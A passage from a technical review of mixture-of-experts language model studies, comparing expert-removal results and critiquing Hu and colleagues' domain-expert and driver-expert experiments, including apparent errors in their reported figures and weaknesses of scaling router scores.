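| Bandarkar and colleagues, control | At random | About 17 to 20 | 4.4% to 5.0% of correct answers lost |

The difference plausibly depends on both how many experts are removed and how they are selected. Random sets of the same size did little damage, so the number alone can't explain it. Selecting experts for a task isn't enough either, because most of the maths experts had little effect on their own. A comparison between inputs can find a group of experts that contribute to the same answer, and removing the whole group leaves fewer experts that can take their place.

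This doesn't mean that the experts are redundant. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the experts for a fact caused 31 percentage points more damage than removing a random set. Spread over 16.7 experts, that is about 1.9 points each. Small separate effects could add up to the total even if no expert could substitute for another. Removing the same experts one at a time would show whether their effects add up or the damage appears only when several are missing.

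The studies also measured different outcomes. The audit used random words in Wikipedia articles, while the study of facts used answers to the same questions used to select the experts. Repeating the audit with the difference score and measuring the loss on answer words would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of text.

Experts may also be the wrong unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons most important for a domain, which are spread over experts that also serve other domains, and found that the model relies on them. However, they ranked the neurons by importance on the domain without subtracting a base rate, so the removed group probably includes neurons that the model needs for all text.

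### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Awakening Dormant Experts*, compared experts chosen by routing with those chosen by intervention. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on sentiment analysis, school maths and MMLU.

Hu and colleagues identified domain experts with the certainty-weighted activation score (CWAS) described earlier, which should be high if the router picks an expert often and confidently. But they interpret low scores in their results as signs of specialisation, writing, for example, that Mixtral's "pronounced low-CWAS experts" indicate stronger specialisation. By their own formula, a low score usually means that an expert rarely runs on the domain, so it is unclear whether the experts they describe as specialised are the ones the score was meant to find.

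To find driver experts, they changed one expert's router score by one unit, ran the model again, and measured how far its predictions moved:

effect of expert i = KL(original predictions ‖ predictions after the change)

This is a much milder intervention than removal, and it can miss an expert that dominates the output. If two experts have gate weights of 0.5 each, raising one score by one unit changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, raising the first expert's score by one unit changes its weight only to 0.98. The predictions would hardly change, even if removing that expert would make them much worse. The divergence measures how much the predictions change, not whether they improve, so an expert can be a driver even if its influence makes them worse.

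Hu and colleagues then weakened each group by multiplying its router scores by a factor such as 0.8. These are the results in their tables, given as accuracy:

| Task | Model | Original | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.441 | 0.431 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek-MoE | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.515 |
| Sentiment | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.613 | 0.542 | 0.503 |
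| Maths | Mixtral | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.752 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-MoE | 0.846 | 0.813 | 0.758 |
| Maths | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.750 |
| MMLU | Mixtral | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.625 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-MoE | 0.476 | 0.455 | 0.470 |
| MMLU | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.591 |

Weakening driver experts did more damage than weakening domain experts in seven of the nine comparisons. For Mixtral on sentiment, the paper's text reports that accuracy fell from 0.514 to 0.431 when domain experts were weakened and to 0.441 when driver experts were. The text probably swaps 0.431 and 0.441, because the table shows that weakening driver experts did more harm, and the text itself draws the same conclusion.

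The results for strengthening experts contain another likely error. On maths, each of the three models has the same accuracy to four decimal places whether Hu and colleagues strengthened its domain experts or its driver experts. Strengthening different groups of experts would be very unlikely to produce identical results in all three models.

Multiplying router scores is also an unreliable way to weaken an expert, because a factor of 0.8 lowers a score of 2 to 1.6 but raises a score of −2 to −1.6. If some of the selected experts had negative scores, the intervention would have strengthened them.

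The tables don't include results for random experts, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the router in general. A fairer comparison between the two groups would repeat the test with random experts that have similar activation frequencies and gate weights, and subtract a fixed amount from every score.
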